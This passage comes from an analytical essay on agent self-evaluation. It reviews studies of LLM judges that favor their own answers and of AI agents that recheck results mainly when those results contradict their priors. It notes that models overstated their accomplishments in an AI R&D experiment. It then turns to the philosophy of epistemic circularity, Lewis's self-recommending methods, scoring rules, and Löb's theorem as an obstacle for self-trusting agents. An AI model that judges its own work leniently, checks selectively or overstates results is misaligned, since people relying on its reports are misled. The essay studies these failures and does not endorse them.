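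The comparison shows that a model's judgments of its own answers differ from the panel's, but not that the panel's are correct. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues reported their results.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good rival twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer in both orders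 when other models had written the pair.

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest bias toward its own responses, choosing them in 74.1 percent of pairs against a baseline of 43.4 percent, a difference of +30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own, choosing them in 19.3 percent of pairs against a baseline of 42.2 percent, a difference of −22.9 points. Eight models favored their own responses, nine were biased against them and three were neutral. A neutral result did not always indicate fairness, because one of the three, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, almost never made the same choice when the order of the two responses was swapped, so it had hardly any stable preferences to measure.

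The label "equally good" is rough. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same response, more than twice the margin that defined a tie. When human experts grouped a deliberately difficult set of responses by quality, they agreed with the automatic labels for 79.8 percent of pairs. A model that rejected its own response may therefore sometimes have noticed a real flaw.

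The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. They intend it to cancel out general preferences, such as a preference for a certain style. But suppose a judge always prefers the longer response and also writes the longest ones. It chooses its own response every time. In pairs written by others, the designated response is the longer one only half the time, so the baseline is 50 percent. The judge gets a bias of +50 points even though authorship doesn't affect its choices. Similarly, a model in the medical study may rank its own answer highly because it writes and judges by the same idea of a good answer. Whether to call this self-preference is partly a matter of definition, but someone who relies on the judge faces the problem in premise 2 either way.

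### Computer checks and human readers

Bias is easier to tell from merit when code can be checked without relying on other models' opinions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used programming problems, where running the code shows whether it passes each test. For the tests that the code failed, they measured how often a judge wrongly said it would pass. They then divided the rate for the judge's own code by the rate for code from unrelated models. Eight of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1, and none had a ratio clearly below 1. Merit can't explain this, because the code had failed every test counted.

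GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although it judged 97 percent of all tests correctly. One possible reason is that a model that programs well makes few mistakes other than those it can't see. If it misreads a problem and then judges its code with the same misreading, the code will look fine.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used human annotators' preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. It examined 12 combinations of a judge and a related model, either the judge itself or another model from the same family. In nine of these, the judge favored the related model by 5.2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini favored its own responses but not those of an older GPT-4, which belongs to the same family.

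| Study | What the judge's verdict is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Other models' rankings of the same answer | All 8 judges favored their own answers |
| Yang and colleagues | An even choice between answers that two other models scored as equal | 8 favored themselves, 9 marked themselves down, 3 were neutral |
| Pombal and colleagues, programming | Tests run by a computer | 8 of 12 judges were clearly more lenient with their own failures |
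| Mikhailov and colleagues | Human preferences | 9 of 12 combinations favored the related model |

The first two studies disagree partly because they tested different models. The two models with the strongest bias in the medical study were from OpenAI, while Yang and colleagues used an OpenAI model only to help set the reference scores. Of their 20 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest on itself, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, had the second-smallest bias in the medical study. The studies may therefore differ more in what they count as neutral than in which models they find biased.

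Whether a model seems to favour its own answers also depends on the measure. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5. The scores alone would suggest that it underrates its own answers, but it ranked them 2.22 places higher than the outside judges did, presumably because it was even stricter with other models' answers. The subject may also play a part. In Pombal and colleagues' test on medical conversations, which used a majority vote of five models as the reference, four of the 12 judges were clearly stricter with their own output.

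In the first two studies, better models were not reliably fairer judges, much as West and colleagues found that ability didn't shrink the blind spot in people. Asking a judge for its reasons does little to expose its mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people models' explanations for their verdicts, without the responses being judged. When a verdict was wrong by the human standard, readers could still tell from 87 percent of the explanations which response the model had chosen, while only 2 percent pointed to the right one.

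### Motivated reasoning in AI agents

An agent can also go wrong before it has an answer to grade, when it decides whether to check a result again. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Eddie Yang (2026) gave four AI agents the records of 20,000 fictional patients and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Only the name of the exposure changed between versions of the data. It was alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "X". In a separate test, all four agents had rated alcohol the most likely cause of the three and the vaccine the least likely.

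In one version of the data, the exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer, which an agent could find by adjusting for differences between patients that existed before the exposure. If the agent also adjusted for later doctor's visits and medication, the estimated effect shrank, because adjusting for events after an exposure can hide part of its effect. In the other version, the exposure was harmless, but the same mistaken adjustment made it look dangerous. The table shows how often each agent based its final answer on this mistake.

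| Agent | Harmful exposure, called alcohol | Harmful exposure, called a vaccine | Harmless exposure, called alcohol | Harmless exposure, called a vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that follows Bayes' rule can reasonably demand more evidence for a claim it considers unlikely, so different conclusions from the same data don't prove bias. But whether an adjustment is correct doesn't depend on which way it moves the result. GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made the mistake more often when it made the vaccine look safer and when it made alcohol look dangerous. Claude Opus 4.8 showed this pattern only for the vaccine.

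The agents also checked some results more than others. After its first correct analysis of a harmful exposure, Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of 4.5 more commands if the exposure was a vaccine, but 1.1 if it was alcohol. It could check its work, but did so mostly when the result contradicted its prior beliefs. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, and it was weaker in two other tasks, on election fraud and military forecasting.

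GPT-5.6 Sol was largely consistent. Its yes-or-no conclusions didn't depend on the description in the medical and military tasks, and it often followed a fixed rule of analysis whatever the result. But it also showed the strongest self-preference of any model in the medical study, so an agent can analyze data carefully and still favor its own answers. Clearer instructions helped GLM-5.2. When the exposure was a vaccine and really was harmful, it identified the harm in 12 percent of runs. This rose to 28 percent when Yang specified which effect to estimate, and to 46 percent when the instructions also identified which measurements came after the exposure. When the exposure was alcohol, the figure was 100 percent with every version of the instructions.

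### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most of these experiments use short answers or artificial data, but Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on work its own staff do. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a round with 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models averaged 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard for employees on any task.

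These grades measure the quality of the work, not whether the models can judge that quality. That ability matters because a model that couldn't recognize when a colleague's work was better would have no reason to learn from it. Epoch also set the standard and applied it, and its staff may favor their own way of working.

Models can overrate their work even when the results can be measured. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated what they had accomplished.

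### What self-evaluation can detect

An agent can find errors it already knows how to recognize, without a second reasoner, if something prompts it to look. Trouche's participants looked when they believed an argument was someone else's, and a single word could prompt Tsui's models. Better procedures can also reduce some biases. When Yang and colleagues had strongly biased models compare answers separately on accuracy, clarity and three other qualities before reaching a verdict, the bias fell by an average of 31.5 percent.

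Self-evaluation works much less well when the agent lacks the skill to see the error or judges by the same mistaken standard that produced it. Skill at producing something doesn't guarantee skill at checking it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested models on difficult sentences written by linguists in 30 languages. Models that translated competently were often close to chance at spotting the ungrammatical sentences, and they tended to err by accepting faulty ones.

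The value of passing a self-check therefore depends on what share of errors the check catches. Suppose 70 percent of the planner's choices are right, and the planner's review never rejects a right choice. If the review catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, then 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 96 percent, of the choices that pass are right. If it catches only 10 percent, the figure is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 72 percent, barely above the original 70 percent. The planner may feel equally reassured in both cases. To find out which one applies, the planner has to test the review on choices whose results are already known.

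## Can a way of reasoning show that it is itself reliable?

To test a review on past choices, the planner has to know how those choices turned out. That knowledge comes from sources such as building records, inspectors' reports or the planner's memory, and a critic can keep asking how the planner knows they are accurate. Each answer relies either on another source or on one the planner has already used.

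### The problem of the criterion

To know which beliefs are true, people need a reliable method for telling truth from error. But to know that a method is reliable, they need to see that it gives the right answers, which requires already knowing some truths. Philosophers call this circle the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces it to the ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus and credits its place in current philosophy mainly to Roderick Chisholm.

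In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) illustrated the problem by comparing beliefs to a pile of apples, an image he took from Descartes. Anyone can sort good apples from bad ones by their familiar look, feel and taste, but beliefs don't come with such a test. Methods for sorting beliefs can themselves be good or bad, so people first need a method for choosing among them, then a method for choosing that method, and so on.

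Chisholm reduced the problem to two questions, "What do we know?" and "How are we to decide whether we know?", and described three responses.

- Particularists start with things they know and work out which methods are good. A particularist planner might start with the fact that the Mill Street bridge fell down, and distrust any record that lists it as a success.
- Methodists start with a method and work out what they know. A methodist planner might decide to trust only audited accounts, and believe whatever they contain about the bridge.
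- Skeptics hold that neither question can come first, so nobody can answer either.

Chisholm, a particularist, objected that methodists adopt a sweeping rule without giving any reason for it, and that the rule may reject good beliefs along with bad ones. David Hume's rule, that knowledge must come from sense experience, left him unable to say whether physical objects exist. Chisholm preferred the approach of Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, who compared a bad method to a wrong road. A traveler may follow it for a long time without suspicion, but can easily see the mistake if it ends in a coal pit.

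This is a good description of how people find out that a method is bad, but it works best when the failure is obvious, as it is with a collapsed bridge or Reid's coal pit. The value of an unbuilt reservoir is harder to see, and a planner who starts from what seems obvious about reservoirs will start from the prejudice against dams. Chisholm also admitted that particularists beg the question, because they assume the knowledge that skeptics deny. He thought that the other two positions did the same, but that his own at least had in its favor the fact that we do know many things.

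Coherentists try to avoid choosing a starting point by beginning with beliefs about both particular facts and methods, and revising both until they fit together. The planner would doubt the audited accounts if they listed the Mill Street bridge as a success, but would doubt a memory of some other bridge if five separate records contradicted it. This approach is probably the closest to what careful people do. The skeptic can still object that it takes the initial beliefs for granted, and that beliefs can fit together well and be false.

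Chisholm also quoted an argument by Cardinal Mercier, a philosopher who revived the problem in the 1880s. Mercier held that no outside authority can provide the ultimate test of truth, because the same doubts apply to the authority, and a person has to find some reason of their own for believing it. If the planner has no sound way of telling good auditors from bad ones, hiring an auditor doesn't give the planner a justified belief about the bridge, even if the auditor is excellent.

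### A fuel gauge that confirms itself

A source of belief might seem to be shown reliable by its own record. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considered the simplest argument of this kind for sense perception. Someone collects a large sample of beliefs that people formed through their senses, checks each one, finds that 97 percent are true, and concludes that the senses are reliable.

It is hard to check the senses without relying on them. If one person believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, a second person can look too, but they also rely on sight. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. A scientific theory that predicted where goldfinches go would also depend on earlier observations. Alston called this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary circular argument because the conclusion, that the senses are reliable, is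 not among the premises. But anyone who had to defend the premises for long enough would end up appealing to that conclusion.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel that makes the same fault look worse. Roxanne doesn't know whether her fuel gauge is reliable, but she believes whatever it shows. When it reads "full", she notes both the reading and that the tank is full, and she counts this as a success. After many such successes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

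Roxanne's test can't fail. A gauge stuck on "full" would pass it every time, because she has no other information about the tank. Suppose she starts out 60 percent confident that the gauge works. A perfect score is certain if it works and equally certain if it doesn't, so by Bayes' rule her confidence should be

0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6

She could repeat the test a thousand times and the figure would still be 60 percent. The planner's review of the bridge had the same defect, because it used the figure that was in question.

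In Vogel's example, however, the gauge does work. This creates a difficulty for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Roxanne reads the dial reliably, her beliefs about the tank are reliable because the gauge is, and generalizing from many cases is a reliable way to reason. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she has learned that her gauge works, and Vogel took this as a reason to reject reliabilism.

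### What is wrong with Roxanne's argument?

Some philosophers, such as Peter Markie and James Pryor, think that such circular arguments fail only to persuade. Someone who doubts the gauge will also doubt the beliefs about the tank that Roxanne uses as evidence, so she can't convince them. Alston agreed that such an argument can't convince someone who truly rejects its conclusion. But Roxanne seems to have learned nothing even though she isn't trying to convince anyone.

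Michael Bergmann holds that circular support is worthless if a person doubts the source or ought to, but can be harmless otherwise. Bondy (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, retells his example of a juror who doubts a witness named Hank but is satisfied on hearing that Hank has claimed to be trustworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody in Roxanne's story doubts the gauge. She merely doesn't know whether it is reliable, and her method still seems too easy a way to find out. For self-evaluation, though, Bergmann's more lenient view and the stricter ones lead to much the same conclusion. An agent that checks its reasoning because it seriously questions whether to trust it is in the juror's position, where even Bergmann gives circular support no weight.

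Others think the argument gives nobody any justification. Richard Fumerton calls the attempt to justify perception by perception "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity". Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, compares it to smelling milk with a heavy cold. The milk wouldn't smell sour even if it had gone off, so the lack of a sour smell is no reason to drink it. Similarly, an unreliable source can produce a flawless record if it is the only check on itself. Bondy adds that there are many such sources, including crystal balls and tea leaves, so people have good reason to distrust any argument of this form.

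Reliabilists can reply that a person can learn from a process without knowing that it is reliable. Alston argued that if a perceptual belief is justified whenever it arises from experience in the normal way and nothing counts against it, then the premises of his argument about the senses are justified before anyone considers the conclusion, and so can support it. The reply has some appeal, since a young child can know that there is a dog in the room without any view about the reliability of eyesight. But Alston later conceded that crystal gazers can similarly say that if crystal gazing is reliable, its record will show that it is. The reply explains how people could know that their senses are reliable, but it doesn't give them a way to tell a good source from a bad one, which is what the planner needs.

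Bondy thinks reliabilists should reject Roxanne's reasoning by their own standard. Inferring that a source is reliable from a record that only the source has checked is itself a process, and it often leads to false conclusions because bad sources pass their own checks as easily as good ones. This conclusion depends on how one sorts processes into types. A reliabilist could treat inferences from working gauges as one type and inferences from crystal balls as another, and the first type would have an excellent record. In *Proper bootstrapping* (2013), Douven and Kelp argue that fairly modest restrictions on such reasoning are enough to protect reliabilism from Vogel's objection.

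The obvious way to block Roxanne's reasoning altogether is to require that people know a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. This leads back to the problem of the criterion. *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen 2010) describes the difficulty. It seems that nobody can trust perception without a prior justified belief that perception is reliable, but it is hard to see where that belief could come from if not from perception.

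Coherentists answer that neither has to come first. A person comes to know particular facts and the reliability of their sources together, once the whole system of beliefs is coherent enough. James Van Cleve pointed out that this doesn't make Roxanne's task any harder. She can go through exactly the same steps, and the only difference is that she gains all the knowledge at the end instead of bit by bit.

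Crispin Wright proposed that people are entitled to trust their basic sources without evidence that those sources are reliable. He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. Every inquiry takes something for granted, so someone who refused to take anything for granted could not inquire at all. Duncan Pritchard objected that this makes it practical to trust the senses but doesn't make them any more likely to be accurate. Even if Wright is correct, his defense covers only the sources that inquiry can't do without, which don't include a fuel gauge or the planner's feel for bridges.

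Some self-checks are more informative than Roxanne's. Alvin Goldman considered what would happen if human vision made random errors. It would produce many contradictory beliefs, and people would notice. If the errors were systematic, people might never find out. For the same reason, the planner's recheck could have caught an arithmetic slip but not a consistent bias toward bridges.

Alston also explained why the demand for justification seems impossible to satisfy. Someone may insist on defending a belief, then every premise of that defense, then every premise of the next one, until nothing remains unexamined. He called the result "fully reflective justification" and argued that no belief can have it, because people have a limited number of sources and soon return to one they have already used. He thought this left ordinary knowledge intact, because people can still justify any particular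 belief as firmly as they like, even though they can't also justify every premise they rely on.

### Using all of one's reasoning to examine one's reasoning

Yudkowsky, who compared the mind to a flawed lens that can correct for its own flaws, takes up the same problem in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He asks why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. The usual answer is that this expectation has worked well so far, but that answer relies on the same expectation it is meant to justify.

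Yudkowsky uses an urn to show that evidence alone can't settle the matter. Nine draws have produced three red balls and six white. If the urn's maker chose the chance of red at random, with every value equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten balls of each color, seven of the eleven that remain are red, so the chance is 7/11. The same nine draws make red less likely than white for an observer who assumes the first setup, and more likely for one who assumes the second. Yudkowsky also imagines minds that think something becomes less likely the more often it happens. Asked why they keep using a rule that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their own rule makes it likely to work next time.

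Yudkowsky recommends examining every assumption, including the ones the examination relies on, with all the intelligence one has. One has nothing else to use, because even the decision to trust a computer program would be one's own. A person might ask how often their memory has been wrong, what kinds of problem they handle badly, and why evolution would have produced a brain that gets some things right. If they find a fault, they should change their way of thinking and look again with the improved version.

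He distinguishes this from relying on a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet is true" and, below that, "A helium atom weighs 20 grams". Nothing connects the sheet with helium, so if the second line were true, it would be a coincidence. Evolution, by contrast, helps to explain why brains might be accurate, because animals that learned nothing from experience would have died out. He also notes that religious believers sometimes lose their faith without first becoming neutral observers, by questioning it from within, for example after noticing that their prayers go unanswered.

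Yudkowsky considers the objection that a badly mistaken mind can follow the same advice and stay mistaken. Most possible minds that had reached agreement with themselves would presumably be wrong, but he replies that human minds are not a random sample, because natural selection shaped them. This may well be true, but people know about natural selection from fossils, experiments and inference from past to future, so the reply relies on the reasoning it is meant to support. A commenter on Worley's forum post *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021) raises the related problem that people who accept new beliefs only if they fit their old ones won't necessarily come to agree on a single truth. Yudkowsky offers no precise test for telling a sound loop of this kind from a worthless one, and leaves it to common sense.

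Still, his advice is reasonable for an agent with faults in some places and sound judgment in others. The planner can reason well about records and arithmetic, and could use these abilities to expose the bias toward bridges. The advice does nothing for Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent, which made no errors of calculation and saw no evidence against its prior. (Whether a formal system can prove that its own proofs are trustworthy is a stricter question, which Löb's theorem addresses.)

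### Methods that recommend themselves

*Immodest Inductive Methods* (Lewis, 1971) made the idea of self-approval precise. An inductive method is a systematic way of going from evidence to degrees of belief. People can use such a method to estimate any quantity, so they can use it to estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including its own. Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals.

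Lewis saw that immodesty is a weak recommendation for a method. He borrowed the example of a crystal gazer who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable, and sees the answer "Yes". But a method that isn't immodest has a worse problem. Lewis imagined that the magazines *Consumer Reports* and *Consumer Bulletin* also reviewed consumer magazines. Readers would need to know which magazine to trust before they could find out which to trust. If *Consumer Bulletin* rated *Consumer Reports* a best buy and itself unacceptable, however, nobody could go on trusting *Consumer Bulletin* completely. The philosopher Adam Elga later extended the comparison to a magazine that recommends one toaster but also tells its readers to follow a rival that recommends a different one. Nobody can follow all of that magazine's advice, because it is inconsistent.

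Anyone who wants accuracy and relies on a method that rates a rival as more accurate should switch to the rival. If the rival rates another method above itself, they should switch again, and they can stop only at a method that rates no rival above itself. Lewis called such a method immodest and concluded that immodesty is necessary for stable trust in a method but not sufficient.

He then asked how many methods pass this test. He used a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had studied, which differ only in how cautiously they learn. Suppose things come in k kinds and a sample of s things contains sᵢ of kind i. Each method adds λ imaginary things to the sample, divided equally among the kinds, so that

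probability that the next thing is of kind i = (sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ)

The planner sorts bridges into those that go well and those that go badly. The table shows the probability that the next bridge goes well.

| λ | After one bridge, which went well | After ten bridges, of which eight went well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 75% |
| 10 | 55% | 65% |
| Infinite | 50% | 50% |

A method with λ = 0 relies entirely on the sample, and one with an infinite λ ignores it. The best λ depends on how uniform the world is. If nearly all bridges turn out the same way, even a small sample is a good guide, so a low λ works better. If they are evenly split, small samples are often misleading, so a high λ works better.

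Lewis followed Carnap in measuring accuracy by the average squared error of a method's estimates over all samples of a given size. To find the λ that a method recommends, take its estimate of R, the sum of the squared proportions of each kind in the whole population. R is 1 if everything is of one kind, and 1/k if the kinds are equally common. The recommended value is

λ′ = (1 − R) / (R − 1/k)

Suppose the planner uses λ = 2, has seen eight of ten bridges go well, and is dealing with a very large number of bridges. R is then almost exactly the probability that the next two bridges turn out alike. The chance that both go well is 9/12 × 10/13, and the chance that both go badly is 3/12 × 4/13, so R is about 0.654. This gives λ′ = 0.346 / 0.154, or about 2.25. By its own estimate, the planner's method is therefore slightly less accurate than the method with λ = 2.25. Repeating the calculation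 with λ = 2.25 gives about 2.36, and further repetitions give values that approach 2.46, where the method is the most accurate by its own estimate.

Lewis proved that, for any sample, exactly one method in Carnap's family recommends itself, so requiring self-approval picks out a single way to learn from experience. But if the sample is empty, or everything in it is of one kind, that method is λ = 0. After one successful bridge, the planner would have to be certain that the next will succeed too. With no evidence, the planner would have to be certain that any two bridges will turn out alike. Lewis considered this plainly unreasonable.

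He kept the requirement of immodesty because he saw no way to justify staying with a method that recommends another. He thought the fault lay in the choice of rivals or in the measure of accuracy, and he preferred to change the measure. Small repairs didn't work. Replacing Carnap's approximation with an exact formula gave the same result. Counting only the samples that fit the evidence also gave the same result when there was no evidence yet. The result of a self-assessment therefore depends partly on which rivals and which measure of success someone chooses.

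### Why forecasters expect to beat their rivals

With a different way of scoring, self-approval becomes almost automatic. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain tomorrow, meaning her degree of belief, is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, the penalty she expects is

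0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

If she reports 0.9 instead, she expects

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

In general, someone with credence p who considers reporting x expects a penalty of

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The last term is zero if x equals p and positive otherwise. So every forecaster whose credences obey the rules of probability expects her own forecast to score better than any different one, whatever the truth is. A rival with a credence of 0.9 expects a penalty of 0.09 from reporting 0.9 and 0.13 from reporting 0.7, so each forecaster expects the other to be less accurate.

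Carnap's measure didn't have this effect because it scored methods over many possible samples, whereas the Brier score here applies to a single forecast based on the information the forecaster has. Changing the scoring rule can also change the result. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 from reporting her credence of 0.7, but only 0.3 from reporting that rain is certain. She would then not rate her own credence as the best forecast, even though her reasoning about the weather would be the same.

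We can judge between the forecasters by comparing their forecasts with the weather, but not by relying on their opinions of themselves. Suppose each repeats their own forecast on 100 similar days and it rains on 90 of them.

| Forecast | Penalty she expects from her own forecast | Penalty she expects from her rival's | Average penalty over the 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
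| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

If it had rained on only half the days, the average penalty would have been 0.29 for the forecast of 0.7 and 0.41 for the forecast of 0.9, though neither forecaster's expectations beforehand would have changed. The planner is in a similar position. With a credence of 0.6 that a bridge will go well, the planner expects an average penalty of 0.24 from forecasting 0.6 and 0.28 from forecasting 0.4. But only two in five bridges go well, so the actual average is 0.28 for the forecast of 0.6 and 0.24 for the forecast of 0.4.

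The forecaster can be immodest in this way and still learn from others. She expects her forecast to beat any other fixed number, but she may expect a colleague with more information to do better. Suppose the colleague reasons just as she does but has looked at the radar. She thinks he is equally likely to forecast 0.9 or 0.5 after seeing it, which average to her own 0.7. She therefore expects his penalty to be 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.17, which is lower than her own expected penalty of 0.21, so she can prefer his forecast to hers without inconsistency. Similarly, a planner who has not read the records can prefer the judgment of an auditor she knows has read them.

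### Testing one source with another

Roxanne can check her gauge quite easily if she uses something other than the gauge. She can fill the tank at a pump and then look at the dial. Suppose that a working gauge would read "full" 95 percent of the time and a broken one 25 percent. If it does read "full", her confidence should rise from 60 percent to

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.85

She learns more from one test of this kind than from a thousand of her own, because a broken gauge would probably have failed it. She would learn less from filling the tank again the next day, since a gauge stuck on "full" would pass every time. Checking the gauge after a long drive would be more useful.

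A critic can ask how Roxanne knows that the pump works. She can check it by filling a container of known size, but the critic can then ask about the container or her eyesight. Eventually she must rely on a source that she hasn't tested, or has tested only with its own help. Alston's argument implies that everyone is in this position, including any auditor, so it can't be a special defect of agents that evaluate themselves. The test at the pump still has value. To dismiss it, the critic would need some reason to think that the pump and the gauge are wrong in the same way.

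The weak claim, that an agent can't be justifiably confident in a choice until something outside the agent has tested it, therefore needs more exact wording. Nobody could give or pass a test that had to come from outside all reasoning, but the planner can often carry out alone a test that only has to avoid the assumption in doubt. For example, the planner could check the 60 percent figure for bridges against the neighboring towns' records, which weren't influenced by the planner's fondness for bridges. The planner would still have to decide how far to trust the records over a strong contrary feeling. This is a question about higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether one's reasoning was sound.

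Hiring an auditor doesn't always provide an independent test. If she asks the planner how well bridges usually do and writes down the answer, 60 percent, she is checking the planner's judgment against itself, as Roxanne did when she checked her fuel gauge against its own readings.

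## Can an agent prove that its own future reasoning deserves trust?

The pump gave Roxanne evidence about her gauge, but not certainty. An agent that wanted certainty could try to prove that its reasoning is sound. Logicians can determine exactly how far this would get by writing the reasoning down as a formal system, a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check every step. An agent that reasons inside such a system has a problem when it must rely on proofs it hasn't seen yet, including its own.

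### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Every proof in T is a string of symbols that can be encoded as a number, so T can express statements about proofs as statements about numbers. □P means "T proves P", and ⊥ stands for an obvious falsehood such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it doesn't prove ⊥.

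Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that such a system "cannot prove that the system itself is consistent". This is less of a loss than it sounds, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. A proof of T's consistency inside T would therefore be no better evidence than the perfect score of Roxanne's gauge, since a faulty system would produce such a proof too.

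Löb's theorem is more troublesome for an agent. Martin Löb proved it in 1955, in answer to a question about sentences that assert their own provability:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it also proves P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is ⊥, since □⊥ → ⊥ means the same as ¬□⊥.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, derives the theorem line by line. The proof needs three facts about provability:

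- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

It also needs a self-referential sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P". In symbols, T proves L ↔ (□L → P). The rest takes five steps.

1. L implies □L → P, so T proves □L → □(□L → P), and therefore □L → (□□L → □P).
2. T also proves □L → □□L. Combining this with step 1 gives □L → □P.
3. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T proves □L → P.
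4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T therefore proves □L, and by step 3 it proves P.

The same reasoning applies to any sentence P. If T contained □P → P for every P, it would prove both that the bridge is safe and that it isn't.

The same reasoning causes a problem for standard logics of knowledge, which include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Ahrenbach shows that if these logics also allow sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", an agent ends up knowing every statement, true or false. Logicians can avoid this by banning such sentences, but Ahrenbach objects that people understand them perfectly well, and he changes the axioms instead.

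### An agent that acts only on proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked how an agent could approve building agents much like itself, which would approve others in turn. They called this tiling because the same design repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem makes this difficult, and they named the problem the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose the town replaces its planner with a program that starts a project only after proving in T that the project is safe. The program aims to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. It reasons as follows.

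1. The successor will start project b only if it has found a proof in T that b is safe.
2. So if the successor starts b, then □Safe(b).
3. To approve the successor, the program has to prove that every project the successor starts will be safe. For this it needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b that the successor might start.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for projects that T also proves safe.

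The program could prove in advance that each possible project is safe, but then it would have done the successor's work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that could trust a successor without predicting its exact actions, since a successor worth building will think of things the original agent couldn't.

The program has the same difficulty with itself. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent's future self is just another part of its environment. If the program plans to look for proofs tomorrow, it can't conclude today that whatever it proves tomorrow will be true.

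Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes how odd this is in practice. A machine builds an assistant to search for proofs and knows for certain that the assistant reasons correctly in T. When the assistant reports a proof that a project is safe, the machine still has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows how the check will turn out.

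A designer could change the rule so that the machine may also act when it has proved that a proof exists. This solves the problem for the assistant, but not in every case. Suppose a dam is safe only if it holds in every future year, and the machine has proved that for each year n, T proves the dam holds in year n. The machine may still be unable to prove that the dam holds in every year.

Weaver shows that no consistent system of this kind can always take that last step. For any number g, T can prove that g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. If this is true, a mechanical check confirms it, and if it is false, T is inconsistent and proves everything. This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves that each such statement is provable. If T could then conclude that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

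### A chain of weaker successors

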